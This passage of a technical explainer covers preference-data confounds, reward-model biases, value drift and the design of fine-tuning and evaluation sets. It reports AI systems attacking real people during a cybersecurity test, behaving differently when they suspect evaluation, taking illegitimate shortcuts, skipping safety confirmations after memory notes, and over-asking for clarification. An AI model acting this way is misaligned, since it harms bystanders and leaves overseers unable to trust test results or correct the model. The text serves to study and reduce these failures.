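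The length rule still has some value at 82%. A model that judges accuracy perfectly doesn't need it, but one that often can't tell which response is accurate can lower its loss by giving some weight to length. Only the third dataset removes that incentive. Collecting more pairs in the original way wouldn't help, because the length rule would still be right in 98% of them. Moya and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts in general.

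A common way of building preference data, which Olmo 3's developers also used, produces such confounds automatically. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what follows if one model always writes the winning response and another the losing one. Let *p*_c be the share of the first model's responses that have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and *p*_r the share for the second. If the models write independently, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

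$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert .$$

If the large model uses lists in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, then "prefer the list" is right 75% of the time, regardless of the responses' quality.

The researchers took an existing preference dataset, whose responses came from many models and had been ranked by another model, and regenerated the responses with fixed pairs of models. With Qwen3 models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the winning response was longer in 81% of cases, compared with 55% in the original data. Two pairs of Olmo 2 models had no such length bias, but formatting could still give the answer away. On math problems, a simple classifier that looked only at features such as bold text and hash marks scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. (This score is the chance that it ranks a random winner above a random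 loser, so 50% is guessing.)

Models trained on the fixed pairs became much better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones than models trained on the original data, but they improved less on benchmarks. A small Olmo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 percentage points from the original data and lost 0.1 from the fixed pairs. Drawing responses from nine models, without anyone judging individual responses, increased the average gains for three out of four models, but these gains were still well below those from the original data. The evidence that stylistic features caused the poor results is indirect, because the researchers didn't remove those features directly.

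### Shortcuts in reward models

Reward models learn these confounds and sometimes exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The researchers rewrote responses to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared reward models' preferences with people's.

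The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and for vagueness. They chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time. This was not much of an error, because people preferred the lists about as often, and a surface feature can be a legitimate part of what people prefer.

The four reward models had all trained on the same preference data, so the researchers could look there for the source of the models' preferences. When only one response in a pair was formatted as a list, the list had won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it had won just 54.4% of the time. Yet across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A slight imbalance in the training data had apparently become a strong preference, although the experiment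 didn't vary the training data to prove it.

Language models that developers use as judges preferred the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, whereas people did so about half the time. If a developer uses such a model to label preference pairs, the labels may therefore favor responses that agree with the user.

Attempts to fix a shortcut can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models preferred correct answers to school math problems over wrong ones. Each correct answer came in a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The oldest model could barely tell the concise correct answers from the wrong ones, but it usually picked the padded correct answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject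 a correct answer when it was long.

All five models also penalized doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one that expressed no doubt. Training a language model with such rewards would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

### Counterfactual pairs and ties

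A *counterfactual pair* deliberately changes one feature to break the link between a shortcut and the label. It serves the same function as a distinguishing case in reinforcement learning. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with existing pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, such as heavy jargon. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the losing response to add that feature, and kept the original winner as the preferred response.

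Fine-tuning reward models on these pairs reduced their average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models chose the response with the feature and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

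The researchers attribute these two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't initially favored lists or sycophancy more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in losing responses, so a model trained on the pairs learns to dislike the feature, though the aim was usually to make the model indifferent to it. Balanced data would also need pairs in which the better response has the feature, and ordinary preference data already contains some. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of human choices in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting.

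Another way to teach indifference is to add *ties*, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature. Each response wins half the time, so if *m* is the difference between their rewards, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This is lowest when the feature makes no difference (*m* = 0). *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) combines ties with pairs that differ mainly in one aspect of quality. It creates some ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so training corrects a reward model that still favors the one with bullet points.

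Moya and colleagues tested which ties help most. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and a random element, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, also predicted the better hotel in training. The test reversed these correlations. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time. With the 500 ties where the original model's rewards differed most, it did so 92.1% of the time. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%.

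Large reward differences show which ties the model currently gets most wrong, and finding them requires only running the model. The method assumes that someone already knows which features are irrelevant and can change them without affecting quality. This was easy for hotel records and emojis but is much harder for a trait like sycophancy, because removing agreement from a response may also remove something true.

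Even a successful correction for one bias can make another problem worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to maximize a reward model's score minus a length penalty. Compared with training without the penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

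A plausible explanation is that caveats add length and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further reduces the reward for including them. The experiment used a penalty instead of counterfactual pairs, but pairs that correct only one feature could have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a real correction from one that replaces one bias with another, because the trained model writes responses that are not in the set. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out this substitution.

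### Why small value gaps teach little

If preference pairs teach only the differences between their two responses, they should not change a model's values when both responses express the same values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this by tracking four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

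Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and it depended on the dataset. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. In Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca made it more supportive and hardly changed its neutrality. The creators of both datasets meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the effect on opinions was unintended.

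Preference training on two popular datasets then left stances mostly where supervised fine-tuning had put them. The researchers compared three methods: DPO; PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. On abortion, immigration and climate change, DPO shifted no stance by more than 0.13. Exceptions included a rise of 0.27 in support on climate change with SimPO.

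Bhatia and colleagues blame a small *value gap*, meaning that the winning and losing responses express nearly the same values. Most pairs in these datasets differed in wordiness, tone or style. The value term in the feature formula above is therefore close to zero while the style terms are not, so adding more pairs mainly reinforces what the model learns about style.

To test the explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large gap between the paired responses. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one response supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers labeled the supporting response as better in half of the experiment and reversed the labels in the other half. When the labels favored support, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the labels favored opposition, which the model rarely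 expressed after supervised fine-tuning, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

PPO had almost no effect in either direction, even with these pairs. The researchers attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty allowed more change. A large value gap therefore lets preference training change a model's values, but how much they change depends on the method and its settings. The study measured opinions on political and social questions. Traits such as honesty may have a larger gap in ordinary preference data, because people who compare answers often look for errors.

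### How one value affects the others

Wide-gap pairs can change the value they target, but they may also change others. In an extreme case, narrow fine-tuning on insecure code leads to broadly harmful behavior. Training for good values can have side effects too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

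To measure such effects systematically, they listed 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work when the user hopes for praise, and not padding answers. They trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 values, using either 4,000 DPO pairs or 5,000 SFT examples per value. They did this with four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

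The DPO pairs came from six public datasets. Another model judged which response in each pair better followed a given value. The researchers kept a pair only if the judge clearly favored one response, and they assigned each pair to a single value. Before DPO, the models went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 20,000 examples that didn't involve any of the 66 values, which avoided the kind of drift Bhatia and colleagues had found. The SFT examples for individual values were synthetic.

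The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. Let *a* be a model's average score for following value *v*₂ before training on value *v*₁, and *a*′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The generalization score is

$$G(v_1,v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A positive score is the share of possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative score is the share of existing adherence that it removed. For example, if a model starts at 0.6, a rise to 0.8 gives a score of 0.5 and a fall to 0.3 gives −0.5. Scoring every combination produces a matrix with one row for each of the 49 trained values and one column for each of the 66 tested values.

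Training on a value closed an average of 26% to 42% of the gap for that value, depending on the model and method. The side effects on other values were smaller but still substantial. For Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, the average score for the trained value was 0.33, and the average absolute effect on other values was 0.18. In the worst case, training on one value eliminated 79% of the model's adherence to another.

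The side effects followed similar patterns in different models, with an average correlation of 0.76 between matrices. The correlations were about 0.9 between models trained with the same method and about 0.6 to 0.7 between DPO and SFT. Training method seems to matter more than which of the four models is trained, but the DPO and SFT data came from different sources, which could explain the difference equally well.

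### Predicting the spread

A developer would prefer to know about side effects before training. Liu and colleagues tried to predict the matrix of generalization scores from the similarity between values, which they measured in several ways. The simplest measure compared vectors that a standard text model produced from the values' written descriptions. Its rank correlation with the scores was 0.05, so it was almost useless for prediction.

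Other measures used the model's internal activations. One of them, the *persona vector*, is the difference between the model's average activations on responses that support a value and on responses that oppose it. The best activation-based measures reached a correlation of 0.45. Applying the ordinary text model to examples of behavior instead of descriptions also helped substantially, though not as much. Two values can apparently sound alike and still affect a model differently, or sound unrelated and affect it similarly.

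Preference pairs that teach different values can work against each other when developers combine them in one dataset. A pair that favors a frank response over a flattering one may also reward coldness if the frank response is colder. If the dataset also contains pairs meant to teach warmth, the two sets partly cancel out, even though a response can be both frank and warm. Developers who plan a dataset from a list of values would probably miss this conflict.

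Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values, with 2,000 DPO pairs for each value. They called a set *coherent* if its values had similar persona vectors on average. To test how firmly each model held to its values, they inserted into the conversation an answer that violated one of them, as if the model had written it, and had the user reply "Tell me more." Models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers measured coherence from descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

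Coherence could therefore help developers decide which values need extra attention in a mixed dataset. But it is a poor reason to leave a value out, since a model may need both frankness and warmth even if they conflict. The experiment also doesn't show whether the side effects of single values add up in a mixture, because it measured how well each model held to its own six values under pressure, not how each value affected the others.

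With a correlation of 0.45, similarity explains only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects (0.45² ≈ 0.20). This is partly because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect warmth more than training on warmth affects honesty. But this limitation is minor, because the best possible symmetric measure would reach a correlation of 0.89.

Accidental differences within the training pairs, such as length or tone, might explain some of the rest. The researchers tested something close to this by computing persona vectors from the actual DPO pairs instead of from generic examples of each value. If the generic vectors had missed important quirks of the training data, this should have improved the predictions considerably. The improvement was small and not statistically significant. Either the quirks matter less than the other evidence on preference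 pairs suggests, or a single average direction for each value is too crude to capture them.

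## Building and checking a fine-tuning set

A developer can prevent some accidental differences between examples by planning the dataset before writing it. Suppose the developer wants to teach an assistant one value, "check with the user before an irreversible action". The developer has to define the value, list what a model might learn instead, and choose examples and tests that distinguish the value from those alternatives.

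The definition must say which actions count. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising web-browsing and coding agents in which a model reviews proposed actions against written criteria. The criteria include whether an action could cause irreversible changes or "require complex steps to undo", and whether it could affect other people. The examples of actions that need approval include sending an email and making a purchase, both of which a developer who thought only of deleted files would have missed.

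The definition must also specify what counts as a check. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a standard for each assumption behind an action. The agent may act if its tools have verified the assumption, if the user has confirmed it, or if the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. For example, if a user asks to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, the agent doesn't need to ask anything if a complete search finds one reservation, but it does if the search finds two. The example below uses a stricter rule, under which the assistant says what will be lost and waits for a yes unless the user has already approved that particular action.

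### Sixteen kinds of prompt

A first draft of the dataset would probably contain many requests to delete things, written in a businesslike tone, for an assistant with tools. A model trained on it could learn to check whenever it sees the word "delete", whenever it has tools, or whenever the user is formal. The first proxy would often fail. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) catalogs ordinary requests that lead computer-use agents to do damage. In 100 cases, or 22.9%, the request emphasized a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, and the agent deleted or reset things to produce it.

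To separate the value from these proxies, the developer can cross irreversibility with the three features, so that every combination appears. Four yes-or-no properties give 16 cells. With 50 prompts in each, the set has 800 prompts, and half of them call for no check. (All the numbers in this design are illustrative. No experiment has shown that 50 prompts per cell is enough.)

| | Irreversible, "delete" | Irreversible, no "delete" | Reversible, "delete" | Reversible, no "delete" |
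|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, formal | 50 train | 50 train | 50 train | 50 train |
| Tools, casual | 50 train | **50 test** | 50 train | **50 test** |
| No tools, formal | 50 train | 50 train | 50 train | 50 train |
| No tools, casual | 50 train | 50 train | 50 train | 50 train |
| Right response | Check | Check | Act | Act |

"Delete this draft" is reversible if the trash folder keeps files for 30 days, so the assistant should do it without checking first. "Wipe the old laptop" is irreversible, even though it doesn't contain the word "delete". In the cells without tools, the user asks for a command to run, and the assistant checks before supplying it. Many of the prompts can be written in pairs that differ by only one fact, such as whether a backup exists.

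Holding out the two cells leaves 700 prompts for training and 100 for testing. In training, each proxy is right exactly half the time, so a model gains nothing by relying on any one of the three features. For example, "check if the request says 'delete'" gives the right response for 200 irreversible prompts and 150 reversible ones, or 350 out of 700.

The two test cells have the same surface features and differ only in whether the action is reversible. A model that relies on surface features will treat both cells alike and score 50 out of 100. The developer should look at the cells separately, because the pattern of errors suggests the cause. A model that always checks, or checks whenever it has tools, will check in both cells. A model that checks only when it sees the word "delete" or a formal tone will check in neither.

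Another choice is to hold out the irreversible cell with none of the three features and the reversible cell with all of them. Each proxy would then score zero on the test, a more dramatic failure. But each would also be right on 400 of the 700 training prompts (57%), so the training set would slightly favor it.

Including prompts that call for no check guards against a model that asks about everything. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the prompt of 36 agents that limited them to what the user's words authorized. When search results showed one matching record but gave the total as two, the share of runs in which the agents acted anyway fell from 54% to 9%. But when only one record matched and acting was right, the same line cut action by more than 20 percentage points in most agents. A test made up only of risky requests would have missed this drop in correct actions.

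The 50 prompts per cell should differ in subject, length and wording, so that a model can't pass by memorizing a few phrasings. Fifty prompts also give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If the model gets 45 right in one cell, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. To detect failures that occur once in a thousand cases, a developer needs a much larger test.

Crossing also works only for the features that someone thought to cross. If every irreversible prompt involves a computer, the rule "check before irreversible actions on computers" fits the data perfectly, and testing on the held-out cells won't show whether the model learned that rule or the more general one.

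The same prompts can supply preference pairs, with one response that checks and one that acts. The checking response is preferred in half of the pairs and rejected in the other half, so a style that tends to accompany questions, such as brevity, is less likely to become a confound. Pairs may not be worth the trouble, though. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried them in its experiments with Gemini's traits, ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely instead of making the better ones more likely, which the DPO loss allows. A bounded version that limits this was sometimes marginally better than SFT, but not consistently, and it was harder to keep stable, so the team decided it wasn't worth using.

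### Reasonable examples that teach a bad habit

To teach "appropriate agency", one of the traits on its list, the Gemini team generated examples in which a user's question left something out and the model asked for clarification. Every example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

A reviewer who read the examples one by one would have approved them all, because the fault was visible only across the whole set, where "always ask" fitted as well as "ask when something is missing". The same problem would arise here if the developer trained only on the irreversible half of the prompts, because "always check" would then be right every time instead of half the time, as it is in the full design.

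The Gemini team built a search for such patterns and ran it after generating each dataset. It has three passes:

1. *Scan.* A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring habits of structure, rhetoric or behavior in each batch.
2. *Cluster.* The pipeline merges duplicates and keeps only the habits that turned up in more than one scan.
3. *Autorate.* Each remaining habit becomes a grading instruction, and a model counts how often it occurs in a larger sample, with one threshold for loose matches and another for unmistakable ones.

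When a model did worse than expected at resisting a simulated client's delusions, the search turned up too many training answers that opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that this led the model to accept the user's beliefs as well. In the synthetic documents, the search found a stock plot in which a character criticizes Gemini, then suddenly realizes that Gemini was right. The team told its generating model to avoid that plot and to avoid text that read like corporate praise.

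The team then tested the suspicion about validation. Emotionally validating openings and openings that immediately agree or disagree with the user's premise each appeared in more than 20% of the chat data. The team removed the examples with one kind of opening and retrained, then did the same for the other. Openings that immediately agreed or disagreed fell from 52% to 41% of the model's responses, and validating openings fell from 26% to 20%. All three models trained on synthetic chats still scored about equally well on the delusion test, and much better than a model trained on none.

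So the experiment did not support the plausible explanation, at least in this setup. Removing a habit from the synthetic data also did not remove it from the model, and both habits fell by only about a fifth. They may occur in the ordinary chats that made up the rest of the training data, or the filter may have missed some cases. With one model per condition, small differences could be chance. The best argument for the search is that the habits changed while the test score did not, so a developer who looked only at the score would not have known about them.

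This search finds only what is too common. It can't find what is missing, such as a dataset with no tool calls in it.

### Mixing in ordinary chats

When every prompt in a fine-tuning set gives the model a chance to display a trait, many kinds of request never come up, and the model can get worse at them. To address this, the Gemini team mixed its synthetic chats with the ordinary fine-tuning data that had produced its starting model. The team had first trained on synthetic chats alone, after the ordinary fine-tuning was finished, and found this much more likely to cause strange collapses in behavior.

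Since a loss of skill can pass for good character, the developer should also measure how often the model completes the reversible tasks.

Ordinary data can also work against the value. Suppose the developer adds 7,000 ordinary chats, and in 350 of them an assistant takes an irreversible action without asking. These cancel out the 350 training prompts that call for a check, so the developer needs to search the ordinary data for such cases before mixing it in. If the synthetic prompts look different from the ordinary ones, the model may also learn to check only on prompts that look synthetic, much as Dubiński and colleagues' models learned to misbehave only on prompts that resembled their insecure code.

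The kind of evidence behind these building steps varies. Controlled experiments, including ones that moved the coin in CoinRun, renamed the moves in Sokoban and added counterfactual pairs for reward models, support breaking the link between a proxy and the right answer. Nobody has tested the 16-cell design as a whole. Anthropic's advice to have a model rewrite each answer also comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step and keeps the rest. The Gemini team removed two patterns in a controlled way, but its advice on mixing in ordinary data comes from experience, and its comparison changed the order of training as well as the mixture. The team says it generally did not run comprehensive ablations on the differences between its successful and unsuccessful document sets, such as planning each text in advance.

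### Tests that change one thing

The held-out cells test new combinations of familiar features. To find out whether the value extends further, the developer needs tests with features that the training data lacks, preferably introduced one at a time. One test could keep the single request but replace files with money transfers. Another could keep the files but put the request at the end of a long conversation, and a third could use another language. If a test changes all three and the model fails, the developer won't know which change was responsible.

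The Gemini team's four behavioral tests differed from its training chats in specified ways, but most of the tests changed several things at once. The email test, for example, added tools, several turns and a threat to the model's autonomy. This makes it a demanding test of whether a trait is robust, but a failure would be hard to trace to any one change.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments are a good model for the narrower kind of test. They kept the request to cancel a reservation the same and varied only what the search returned:

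| Search result | Runs in which earlier agents acted |
|---|---|
| One match exists, and the search shows it | 80% |
| Two exist, the search shows one and gives no sign of the other | 79% |
| Two exist, the search shows one and reports a total of two | 54% |
| Two exist, and the search shows both | 20% |

In the last two rows, the agent has the same reason to ask, yet the earlier agents were far more likely to stop when they could see both records. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never acted in either case. But when nothing signaled a second record, they acted in at least 93% of runs. No fine-tuning set could fix that, because the agent had no way of knowing about the second record, so the remedy is a better search tool.

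A developer can vary reversibility in the same way. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier agents a tool for undoing the action. Agents that had held back acted more often, as one would hope. But of the 12 agents that acted despite the reported second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they acted. If the developer wants the assistant to mention doubts after a reversible action, the training set has to teach that separately.

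### Pressure over several turns

Some failures, such as giving in when the user objects, can only appear over more than one exchange. In the Gemini team's five-turn test, a model called the auditor applied the pressure, deciding before each turn whether to press harder, ease off or try a different approach. The team found this particularly useful for improving its method, because an adaptive opponent is harder to overfit to than a fixed list of questions. This too is a practitioner's judgment rather than the result of a comparison.

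For the example value, the auditor could say that it is in a hurry, that a colleague has already approved, or that it is tired of being asked. The last is a serious threat even when the user means no harm. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agents wrote notes for future sessions, one of which read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

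The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks in new sessions. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check before acting less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The effect was about as strong in everyday situations as in coding, although all the notes came from coding. Notes that overstated the permission were only part of the cause, because a plain transcript of the earlier session also raised the rates, to 10–60%.

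These agents had not been fine-tuned on the chores, so the experiment is not direct evidence about training data. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on a single-session test but fail once it has a memory of an earlier conversation. A fair test should also include new chores that the permission does cover, where asking again would be a mistake.

### What the model says and what it does

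Interviewing a model takes little effort, but the earlier shipping and Gemini experiments showed that its answers can be misleading. The developer can directly measure the gap between what the model says and what it does by asking whether a given action calls for a check and then, in a separate session, giving it the task. The developer can calculate how often the model checks in the cases where it said it should.

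Most of Zhao and colleagues' earlier agents could correctly report the number of matching records when asked. Most of those agents still ignored that number and acted on the single visible record in at least a quarter of runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same gap in a more serious case. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that goes through software other people rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. In simulated replays, it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning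 mentions a simulation.

### When the model suspects a test

The opposite problem is a model that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

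Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and the 96% comes from a single test. But a rate that high makes a good score hard to interpret. Suppose a model checks before irreversible actions 98% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, its measured rate is

$$0.96 \times 98\% + 0.04 \times 60\% \approx 96\%.$$

If the model is suspicious in only 10% of real conversations, its rate across all real conversations is about 64%. The developer could look only at test runs where the model isn't suspicious, but a test of 100 prompts would include only about four such runs.

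A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

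Results conflict on how much the suspicion changes behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the LessWrong user peralice added one line to a coding task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested only one task, and calls the results very tentative.

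By contrast, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the internal signal for test awareness in two models and found no increase in self-preserving choices. In one model, the rate of these choices fell from 33.2%, but it also fell when the researchers strengthened the signal, so the change may be noise.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that, unexpectedly, all six models studied at OpenAI behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model can apparently fail a test just because it misjudges what the test is about.

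For the example value, this suggests running the held-out prompts in several versions: unchanged, with a line saying that this is a test, and with lines giving a right or wrong purpose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the desired result *evaluation invariance*, meaning that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. The post notes that Anthropic judged test awareness to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behavior. If the added lines change the score, the score on the unchanged prompts is a poor forecast of behavior outside tests. If they don't, the developer has some reassurance, though a model that already suspected a test might ignore a line confirming it.

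Making tests more realistic addresses the cause. The Gemini team has a model check each audit scenario for realism before it starts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. The developer can't let an agent take irreversible actions during such a replay, so it would have to simulate the agent's tools convincingly.

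OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents and built tests from the failures it had observed, with tasks as long as those in real use. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behavior in deployment. This is a developer's experience rather than a controlled result, because OpenAI rebuilt other safeguards at the same time. Still, it is one of the few reports that compare test scores with later behavior in deployment.
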